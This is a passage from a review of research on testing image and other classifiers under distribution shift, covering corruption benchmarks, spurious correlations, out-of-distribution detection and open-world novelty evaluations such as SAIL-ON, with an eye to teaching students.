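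Evidence that beginners fixate on accuracy comes mainly from outside the classroom. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed and surveyed people without formal training who were building models for their own purposes. Many treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of performance. They had not learned this from course grades, so a leaderboard may reinforce a habit that students already have.

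None of these studies measured whether students understood distribution shift, though doing so would not be especially hard. In *Integrating machine learning concepts into undergraduate classes* (2022), instructors gave students a concept quiz at the start and end of a semester, with questions on topics that included training and testing. Students improved in every area they had covered in class. They preferred side-by-side delivery of the material to workshops, although workshops appeared to teach them more. Enthusiastic comments about a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that students learned from it.

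## Whether gains on known shifts carry over to new ones

How much a fixed list harms students depends partly on whether Hendrycks and Dietterich were right to expect general gains from ImageNet-C. Results since 2019 are mixed. Training on one kind of corruption helps mainly with similar kinds, and a model's corruption score does little to help predict its performance on natural shifts once its ordinary accuracy is known. But large models trained on web images have become much better even at handling distortions that were probably absent from their training data.

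### Training on similar corruptions

A simple way to test for transfer is to train on every corruption in a list except one, then test on that one. *MNIST-C* (2019) reports this experiment with corrupted images of handwritten digits. The corruptions raised the error rates of convolutional networks about tenfold, and training on all but one corruption improved performance on the omitted one only minimally.

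Something similar happens with photos. By 2021, several new kinds of data augmentation had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated why in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They developed a measure of similarity between augmentations and corruptions, and found that training on an augmentation worked better against corruptions that were more similar to it. They then generated new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and found that models trained with the recent augmentations were significantly less robust to them.

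An augmentation method that applies many different changes at random may do well on ImageNet-C because those changes include something close to most of the benchmark's corruptions. Only a small fraction of the method's images will look like any one corruption. But in a supplementary experiment, Mintun and colleagues found that increasing this fraction brought only minor improvements, so a few similar images seem to be enough.

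This suggests that an ecologist who expects blurred photos can benefit from training on blur, but that doing so is unlikely to help with fog on the lens or a cracked camera housing.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a higher score under shift may just mean that a model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects. They fitted a curve β that predicts the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model from its standard accuracy, then defined a model's effective robustness as the amount by which it beats the prediction:

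ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the shifted test, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of +7 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, although it is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

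A technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the technique produces. Adversarial training often does not raise shifted accuracy. In one test on video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame but were correct less often.

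The study covered 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these models, 78 were ordinary, 86 used a technique meant to increase robustness, and most of the rest had trained on much more data. The natural shifts included ObjectNet, several sets of video frames, and ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

Effective robustness to corruptions poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Models differ little on ImageNetV2 once accuracy is taken into account, which may weaken any correlation, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts.

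Some individual corruptions were better predictors, including brightness and Gaussian blur. But models trained on these two showed no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets, so a student would be wrong to infer from the correlation that such training helps with natural shifts.

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone didn't explain the gains, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

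ImageNet-R is an exception. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter images synthetically, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on its paintings, toys and embroidery. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points in relative robustness. Training on synthetically altered images can therefore help with a natural shift, possibly because it changes textures, as renditions do.

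### Accuracy on the line

The standard accuracy of ordinary models predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similarly strong correlations across model architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times, but weaker ones on some shifts, such as certain corruptions of CIFAR-10 and the WILDS tumour slides.

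Researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". The line appears once each accuracy has been converted with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if there is one number a such that, for every model f,

Φ⁻¹(acc_standard(f)) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted(f))

For example, Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. If a = 2, a model with a standard accuracy of 97.7% should score about 84% on the shifted data, and one with 84% should score about 69%.

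If this always held, a class could work on ordinary accuracy and expect performance under shift to improve too. Robustness suites would show how much accuracy drops under shift, but they would rarely change which model looks best.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the pattern more broadly. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on new tasks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. From 36 datasets, they formed 172 pairs of a training dataset and a shifted test dataset, including pairs from PACS, Terra Incognita and WILDS. The results fell into four patterns.

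| Pattern across models | What it means |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Models with higher standard accuracy also do better under shift |
| Vertical line | Models with nearly equal standard accuracy differ widely under shift |
| Horizontal line near zero | No model does well under shift, whatever its standard accuracy |
| Scattered cloud | Standard accuracy says almost nothing about accuracy under shift |

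Standard accuracy was still the best single predictor that did not require shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues also applied 17 kinds of corruption at five severities to the standard test images. Accuracy on the corrupted images correlated strongly with accuracy under natural shift, but standard accuracy already provided most of that information. Accuracy on other naturally shifted datasets from the same task was a better predictor than either. An ecologist choosing between classifiers for a new site should therefore learn more from photos of other unfamiliar sites than from artificially blurred photos of the old ones.

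The corruption scores predicted robustness better for models trained on artificial images, such as sketches or simulations, and tested on real ones than for models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. Training with augmentation tended to raise accuracy on natural shifts, especially when training data were scarce. So augmentation can be worth using even when a corruption score doesn't measure its benefits well.

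Wenzel and colleagues never found that better standard accuracy consistently went with worse accuracy under shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) did find such cases, on the WILDS tumour slides and on four of five other datasets. They warn that choosing models by standard accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, would in these cases favour models that do worse under shift.

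### When a shift leaves the shortcuts intact

Gains on shifted data are reassuring only if that data would expose the mistakes that matter. Many of these mistakes come from spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies a label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis, so the model could miss untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

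Testing at a second hospital may not reveal this problem. In a simple example, half the patients at each hospital have a collapsed lung. One classifier uses only the appearance of the lungs and is right 80% of the time at every hospital. Another uses only the presence or absence of a tube.

| Hospital | Lung classifier | Tube classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, where tube and diagnosis agree in 90% of X-rays | 80% | 90% |
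| Second hospital, where they agree in 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Emergency department, where nobody has a tube yet | 80% | 50% |

A benchmark that used the second hospital as its shifted test would rank the tube classifier first. Only testing in the emergency department shows why that classifier is the wrong choice for diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most widely used benchmarks resemble the second hospital. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong rising line should not appear when these conditions hold. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker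 in the new data. But Salaudeen and colleagues found rising lines in many of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS. They call these datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

This may also explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found ERM so hard to beat. A method that avoids shortcuts gains nothing on a test where the shortcuts still work, and may lose accuracy by ignoring them. Colored MNIST fits this explanation, because its colour cue changes between domains and IRM did much better than ERM on it under the oracle rule.

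A dataset with a rising line can be misspecified for testing reliance on shortcuts and still be a good test of whether a tumour detector will work at another similar hospital. The paper's later abstract recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break the usual correlations and so make it possible to test for shortcuts.

### Failures inside a rising average

A line can also rise while better models do worse on some of the images. Suppose 84% of the photos at a new site are easy and 16% are hard. Model A gets 80% of the easy photos and 60% of the hard ones right, for a total of 76.8%. Model B gets 95% and 40%, for a total of 86.2%. Model B's total is 9.4 points higher, but it recognizes the animals in a third fewer of the hard photos.

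Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to search for shifted test images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted test images each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to look for a subset of a given size with this pattern. They chose the subsets with one group of models and checked the subsets with another.

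In one example, from Terra Incognita, the correlation between models' standard and shifted accuracy was 0.89 on all 6,122 photos from the test camera, but −0.77 on 1,000 of them that OODSelect picked out. The selected photos included infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats, while those left out included bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. Models that were better on familiar photos apparently depended more on conditions such as daylight.

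The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Size of subset | Share of shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 250 | 6% |

An optimizer that searches for bad subsets should find some, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so OODSelect was selecting for something other than difficulty or wrong labels. But the team tested the subsets only with new models, not with new images, so an ecologist can't use the shares to predict how many such photos to expect at the next site.

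Spurious correlations also make failures harder to predict. Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy-predicting algorithms in *ODP-Bench* fail on groups defined by strong spurious correlations. Grouping alone does not explain the failure. When Yu and colleagues divided PACS by object class, which creates groups without a strong spurious correlation, five of the algorithms ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

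### New distortions for web-trained models

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, to check whether ImageNet-C's corruptions are still new to web-trained models. They easily found pictures with similar corruptions. A model trained on such a collection may recognize a dog in the fog because its training data included many foggy photos.

The six distortions in LAION-C are meant to be rare even on the web. Mosaic rebuilds a photo out of small pictures with similar colours. Vertical Lines redraws it as short strokes, and Glitched shifts parts of it sideways and separates the colour channels. Geometric Shapes covers it with coloured shapes, and Stickers covers it with patches from other photos. Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares. LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photos in each of 16 broad classes,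 such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of about 131,000 test images.

Li and colleagues can't prove that no model had trained on a similar image, but they have some evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unusual. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION.

They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, each of whom saw 600 images in the main experiment. Participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, then two seconds to click on one of the 16 classes. The table compares the best human score on each distortion with EVA-G, the best model overall, and with a large vision transformer, ViT-H, before and after it trained on the six distortions.

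| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

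EVA-G beat the best person by a wide margin on three distortions and lost on the other three. A related model, EVA02-L, was slightly ahead of the best person on Vertical Lines and almost level on Glitched. The average person scored 47.0%, GPT-4o 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both general-purpose models are now old, and current ones may well do better. Only a few years earlier, people had far outperformed the best models on distorted images.

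Critics of fixed lists can point to the last two columns. ViT-H gained about 30 points on average by training on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, and they suspect that the model succeeded by using cues people would not use. They ask others not to train on LAION-C, because it would then no longer test models on unfamiliar distortions. ImageNet-C has already had this problem. Its images have not changed since 2019, but a high score may now reflect familiarity with the distortions rather than an ability to cope with new ones.

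Supporters of suites can point to EVA-G, which had probably not trained on mosaics or checkerboards but still did far better than a ResNet-50, which averaged 19.9%. A model's rank on ImageNet-C is also a fair guide to its rank on the new benchmark. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the Kendall rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66. If there are no ties, the two benchmarks rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

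This is real transfer, but it doesn't show that improving a model on one corruption after another causes the transfer. The best models are large and trained on huge datasets, and those advantages could raise both scores. A student who lowers a small network's mCE by adding noise to its training images hasn't enlarged the model or collected more data, so the gain may not carry over to new shifts.

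Some of the improvement may also come from shortcuts. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly, apparently by using what remains of the background. That works in LAION-C because the distortions leave a boat near water, but it would fail for a boat in a garage. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, with agreement of about 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

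### When pretraining has already covered the test

DomainBed also has the problem of familiar test data. Its networks usually start from weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos, so a hidden domain of photos isn't really unseen. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters by training networks in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the training domains. Linear probing adjusts only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If a good score comes mainly from what the network learns in the training domains, full fine-tuning should score clearly higher than linear probing.

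| Hidden domain | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four styles | 67.9% | 65.5% |

For PACS photos and for Office-Home, linear probing, which trains only the last layer, did at least as well as fine-tuning the whole network on the three training domains. The advantage of fine-tuning grew as the hidden domain became less like ImageNet. Linear probing also lost its lead on Office-Home when the networks had been pretrained on images without labels. With one such pretraining method, it scored 43.4% and fine-tuning scored 57.3%.

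Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information, but they agree that someone who only wants the best classifier should use the strongest pretrained weights available. An ecologist, for example, would probably consider the information useful knowledge. The leak matters when a researcher credits a domain generalization algorithm with accuracy that came from pretraining on ImageNet.

The choice of pretraining also changed the ranking of ten algorithms. Yu and colleagues switched a ResNet-50 to pretraining without labels and, where the dataset was large enough, tested on two hidden domains at once. Fishr then fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in score, since Fishr ended up only 0.3 points behind ERM. Still, students who had learned from the old leaderboard that Fishr beats ERM would have learned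 a result that depended on the starting weights.

SWAD, which favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, came first on every leaderboard. It beat ERM by 3.3 points with both the usual and the new pretraining, and by 2.0 with a vision transformer. This makes it a stronger candidate for a general improvement than a method that wins under only one set of conditions.

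*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines methods that fine-tune models pretrained on web images. It finds that perceptual similarity between test and pretraining data has only a limited effect on how well these methods generalize, but it does not rule out that recent benchmark gains come from better pretraining rather than better fine-tuning methods.

### Training on many misleading cues

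A longer and more varied list of known shifts might teach a model something it can use on shifts outside the list. The best evidence for this comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that answer questions about images. Such a model may say the weather is rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators narrowed these to 194 where a spurious cue could explain the error. For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue. This left 124 different spurious correlations, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones.

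On the real images, all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best two scored 37.9%. These results are less alarming than they look because the researchers selected the questions for being hard, which largely explains GPT-4o's score of 15.3%. The images in ImageNet-A were also selected for being hard, and Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on it rose very quickly among models only slightly better than the ResNet-50 used to select them.

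The training experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative. They trained two models on synthetic images containing some spurious correlations, then tested them on real images containing different ones.

| Model and training | Unseen spurious correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen, spurious cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen, spurious cues and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |
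| Llama, no extra training | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama, spurious cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama, spurious cues and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |

On the unseen cues, training on ordinary questions alone barely changed Qwen's score and raised Llama's only to 48.8%, so most of the gain came from the misleading examples. Simply warning the models about spurious features also helped, but much less, raising Qwen's score from 37.9% to 51.6% on the full set of 124 real images.

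The models' worse performance on ordinary questions makes the result harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene, and had previously used shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. But the models could instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, because the most obvious cue in the training examples usually suggested a wrong one. That would help on new misleading images but hurt on ordinary ones, where an umbrella usually does mean rain. Adding ordinary questions to the training made the drop in performance smaller but also reduced the gain.

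The unseen correlations were also not completely new, because they came from the same question collections, the same model's errors and the same selection process as the training examples. The experiment therefore shows transfer from a varied set of correlations to others that could have been included in it. This is still encouraging for teaching, because a class that practises on many different misleading cues may be better prepared for the next one than a class that practises on fifteen kinds of image damage.

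Shortcuts also occur in audio. In *SpurAudio* (2026), models learn to classify sounds from one or five labelled examples per class. In the hardest tests, a new recording shares its background with examples of the wrong classes. Accuracy fell step by step as the backgrounds became more misleading, even with five examples per class.

### What a class on ImageNet-C alone would get wrong

A web-trained vision transformer scores higher on ImageNet-C than an older ResNet-50, but this is poor evidence that it copes better with conditions it has never met, because it has probably trained on plenty of fog and blur. Students who compared the two models only on ImageNet-C might still draw that conclusion. They would be right about which model is better, since such transformers also do much better on LAION-C.

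The students could make the opposite mistake with an augmentation method, by concluding that the ResNet-50 has become more robust because its mCE fell by ten points. They would need to know how similar the augmentations are to the fifteen corruptions, and whether the network also improved on clean photos. The findings of Mintun and Taori suggest that much of the gain could disappear on a corruption unlike the others or on photos from a different source.

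High scores on ImageNet-C might also convince students that models have nearly solved distribution shift. The benchmark doesn't test how a model uses backgrounds, because it corrupts the whole photo and leaves the subject in its usual surroundings. A classifier that recognizes bobcats partly by dry grass could score very well on all fifteen corruptions and still miss a bobcat in a car park.

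## Whether open-ended novelty can be tested or taught

Readiness for unlisted events is hard to test because putting an event into the test also puts it on a list. Suppose a teacher adds the capuchin carrying a baby howler to a camera-trap suite. Next year's students can prepare for monkeys carrying other monkeys, so the suite again measures how well they handle what they knew was coming. On this view, a suite can grow forever without testing open-ended novelty.

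This is true of a fixed set of cases, but a test can also be a procedure that keeps producing new ones. Someone who did not build the model supplies a case, the builders run their model on it once, and the case then becomes practice material. The case is new to the builders, whose preparation is being tested, even though the person who supplied it already knows it. A teacher can therefore supply cases that are new to a whole class.

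If G is the procedure and R_e(f) is the model's risk on case e, the test estimates

E[R_e(f)], for e drawn from G

An ecologist wants the same average over Q_t, the environments the classifier will encounter. The test is useful only to the extent that G resembles Q_t, and nobody can check that in advance. As with test cameras, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of independent novelties, not the number of photos. If a model handles 15 of 20 independent novelties, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 51% to 91%.

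Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) give the main objection to this answer in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They argue that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds and transformations it can enumerate "form, by definition, a closed world". For example, a program that pastes random obstacles onto photos will never produce a capuchin abducting a howler monkey. The objection is sound for any fixed program, but it is weaker when people keep revising the procedure or when the cases come from events that nobody arranged.

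### Unknowns borrowed from other datasets

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the closest the suites come to testing novelty, but its unknowns usually come from other datasets, and results depend heavily on which ones the makers choose. The practice continues in the object detection benchmark described in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026).

Researchers often split a dataset's classes at random into known and unknown, train and test a detector, and average the results over up to five such splits. If 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are known, there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ possible splits. In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how much luck this procedure involves. They ran 1,000 splits for each of five methods on several image datasets. They then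 repeatedly drew five results per method, as if each draw were a separate published experiment, and recorded which method won.

Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of ranking first, so a paper's conclusion about which was best would depend largely on luck. Five or fewer splits were enough to establish a significant difference in only six comparisons between two methods, and in several even 1,000 were not enough. Kirchheim and colleagues also found that a simple detector often had more trouble with random noise than with unknown classes from its own dataset, so similar-looking classes are not always the hardest test.

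More data does not make one detector best everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the roughly 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5 consistently outperformed the others. The table gives AUROC on the near-OOD sets for the baseline and two other methods.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (baseline) | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| KNN, distance to the nearest training examples | 90.6% | 71.1% |
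| ASH, which trims the network's internal activations | 75.3% | 78.2% |

Among the methods that work on an already trained classifier, KNN does best on CIFAR-10 and ASH does best on ImageNet. Each does worse than the baseline on the other benchmark. The known classes, the network and the outliers all differ between the two benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a student who tried only one benchmark would recommend the wrong detector for the other.

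### Outliers that are not outliers

Some test sets penalize good detectors because images labeled as outliers contain known objects. An outlier for ImageNet is supposed to contain none of its 1,000 classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen ImageNet outlier sets. Setting aside unclear cases, they found known objects in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, but in only 2.5% of the images from a set of plant photos.

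Even a perfect detector would do badly on Places, because it would correctly treat 59.5% of the images as normal and the benchmark would count this as a mistake. If it scored those images just like other normal ones, its AUROC would be 0.405 + 0.595 × ½, or about 70%. A better model can also score lower than a worse one. In one photo of a flying fox, a vision transformer lost credit for confidently recognizing the oranges in the background. An older ResNet-50 missed the oranges, guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and got credit for being unsure.

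Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, of 5,879 images in 64 classes, checking every image themselves. They also made simple synthetic images of the kind a faulty camera might produce. Many detectors did poorly on these, particularly methods that did well on natural photos. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not choose NINCO's classes at random, because no one can draw a random sample of the concepts that might turn up later.

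Other sets are too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out two popular ones because obvious artifacts in the images gave the outliers away. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO among its near-OOD sets for ImageNet, but the other near-OOD set is SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects in 41.6% of their sample from it. (OpenOOD uses 980 of the original 1,000 classes, which may remove some of the problem.)

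A mistake in the known data can do even more damage. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, to a test that treated office memos as unknown although the model had trained on them. Removing memos from training raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of normal and outlier datasets for signs of this error. The check flagged only one pair, which was already known to be unusually hard, so the standard suites seem free of this fault.

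### The objection that detectors answer another question

Cleaner data would not answer the objection that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can reveal whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained only to separate foxes from coyotes may classify a wolf as a coyote with high confidence.

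Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If π is the share of outliers among all inputs, the odds that x is an outlier are

[p(x | outlier) / p(x | normal)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Nobody can calculate the first ratio without some idea of what outliers look like, so the design of the detector has the same problem as the list.

In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, one number x, say brightness, describes each photo. Known photos follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unknown photos have the same spread, but their mean is either 2 or −2.

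| Outlier score | AUROC if unknown photos are brighter | AUROC if they are darker |
|---|---|---|
| x | 92% | 8% |
| Distance from 0 | 86% | 86% |

The first score is ideal if the designer guesses the direction correctly and fails badly otherwise. The second loses about 7 points but works in both cases. A general detector can therefore be useful even when the designer doesn't know what to expect, but real images can differ in many more than two directions. With ImageNet networks, choosing the features that best suited one outlier set improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one set made the detector worse on others.

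Training a model on example outliers, known as outlier exposure, mainly helps it detect similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then put bottles and cans in that category but could not reliably put hamsters and mice there. In another experiment, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. They advise researchers to decide first whether a model should cope with a shift or flag it.

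The builders' remedies mostly address earlier complaints. Two years before this critique, Zhang and colleagues blamed the lack of a winner partly on inconsistent evaluation and offered a common protocol. Kirchheim and colleagues recommend many more random splits and tests of statistical significance. These measures make comparisons fairer but can't supply the missing ratio. Balachandran distinguishes faults that a better protocol can remove from the limitation that Li's group describes, and found signs of that limitation in clean tests too. In many cases, a classifier trained on labelled outliers could identify them almost perfectly, while no detector without such labels matched it.

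Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. That is a good practical reason to use larger models, although the largest one they tested still made errors on difficult outliers.

The scores also do little to help an ecologist identify what a flagged photo shows. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors separated normal images from several kinds of outlier but gave the different kinds heavily overlapping scores.

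### SAIL-ON and withheld novelties

The US defence research agency DARPA (2019) announced a programme called SAIL-ON for AI that must act in changing conditions. The programme tested whether an AI system noticed a novelty and what it did next. It began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020).

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates explicit or implicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. It criticizes earlier research in which the people who built a solution also invented the novelty for testing it. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams write software that generates novelties, others build the AI systems, and a government team check the results. DARPA preferred unpredictable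 generators to a selection from a long list prepared in advance.

The programme still needed a list of the kinds of novelty. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists its eight levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard versions. This goes well beyond the fixed tasks of the benchmark suites, but teams that know the eight levels can prepare for each one. In *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, Xu (2024) warns that such partially open worlds could shift attention towards problem-specific skills, but considers them useful if researchers examine their assumptions.

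In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues describe the tests from a participant's perspective. The developers of each game revealed a few example novelties and kept the rest secret. A trial was a series of games, and in some trials a novelty arrived partway through without warning. The agent had to report it and keep playing well. In the crafting game Polycraft, for instance, an axe reduces the effort of breaking up trees, but making one takes more effort than it can save in one game, so a sensible agent uses an axe if it already has one but doesn't make one.

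An agent's success at detecting a novelty can differ greatly from its success at coping with it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of a Monopoly-playing agent that won 76% of its games when nothing changed. Under one kind of hard novelty, its detection accuracy was 32%, but it won 82% of its games. Under another, its detection accuracy was 48%, but it won 29% of its games, while the best competing agent won 43%.

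Boult and colleagues separate the two in their theory. Dissimilarity measures how far the world has moved from past experience, and regret measures how much worse the agent's action a is than the best action a* in the new world w:

regret = loss(w, a) − loss(w, a*)

Boult's group illustrates this with a simulated cart that must balance a pole. Reasonable changes in gravity or in the strength of each push did not affect a near-optimal agent's performance, so the world could change in a novel way without causing any regret. The capuchin photos are a harder case, because a correct species label causes no regret there either. The group warns against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task.

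The trials had weaknesses that a teacher could easily repeat. Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms improved an agent's detection score because so many trials contained a novelty. One of their lessons, "Simulation Bug or Novelty?", would have helped the Berkeley students who mistook a fault in their own code for a lack of robustness. Their working definition of novelty, borrowed from Pat Langley, covers changes that are detectable, sudden and persistent. It would exclude the drift caused by ecologists gradually moving their cameras away from the foxes.

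Each agent also started every trial afresh, so the trials could not show whether encountering one novelty prepares a system for the next. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, argue that a fully developed system should get better at handling novelty through such encounters, as an immune system does.

### Novelty that nobody designed

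A benchmark can also get its novelty from changes in the world over time. *ETH-TraceBench* (Kirtac and Maple, 2026) uses records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people trade through software called protocols. The main task is to recognize which transactions are trades made through these protocols. Researchers train models on data from 2021 to 2024, tune them on the first half of 2025, and test them on the second half.

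Kirtac and Maple report results for the passage of time separately from results for several kinds of novelty. One kind is a new pool, which is another pot of tokens, often within a familiar protocol. Another is a new protocol, which may work differently. They also separate out transactions whose event type, or combination of event and contract, never occurred in training. The table gives macro-F1 for three simple models.

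| Model | All test data | New pools | New protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceStats-GB | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.794 |
| TopicEmitterTrace-SGD | 0.924 | 0.897 | 0.743 |
| TopicEmitterHashMLP | 0.959 | 0.935 | 0.766 |

Judging by their overall scores, the models perform well on later data, but all three do much worse on new protocols. The best model overall also drops to second on new protocols. A single score for "temporal shift" would not have shown either result.

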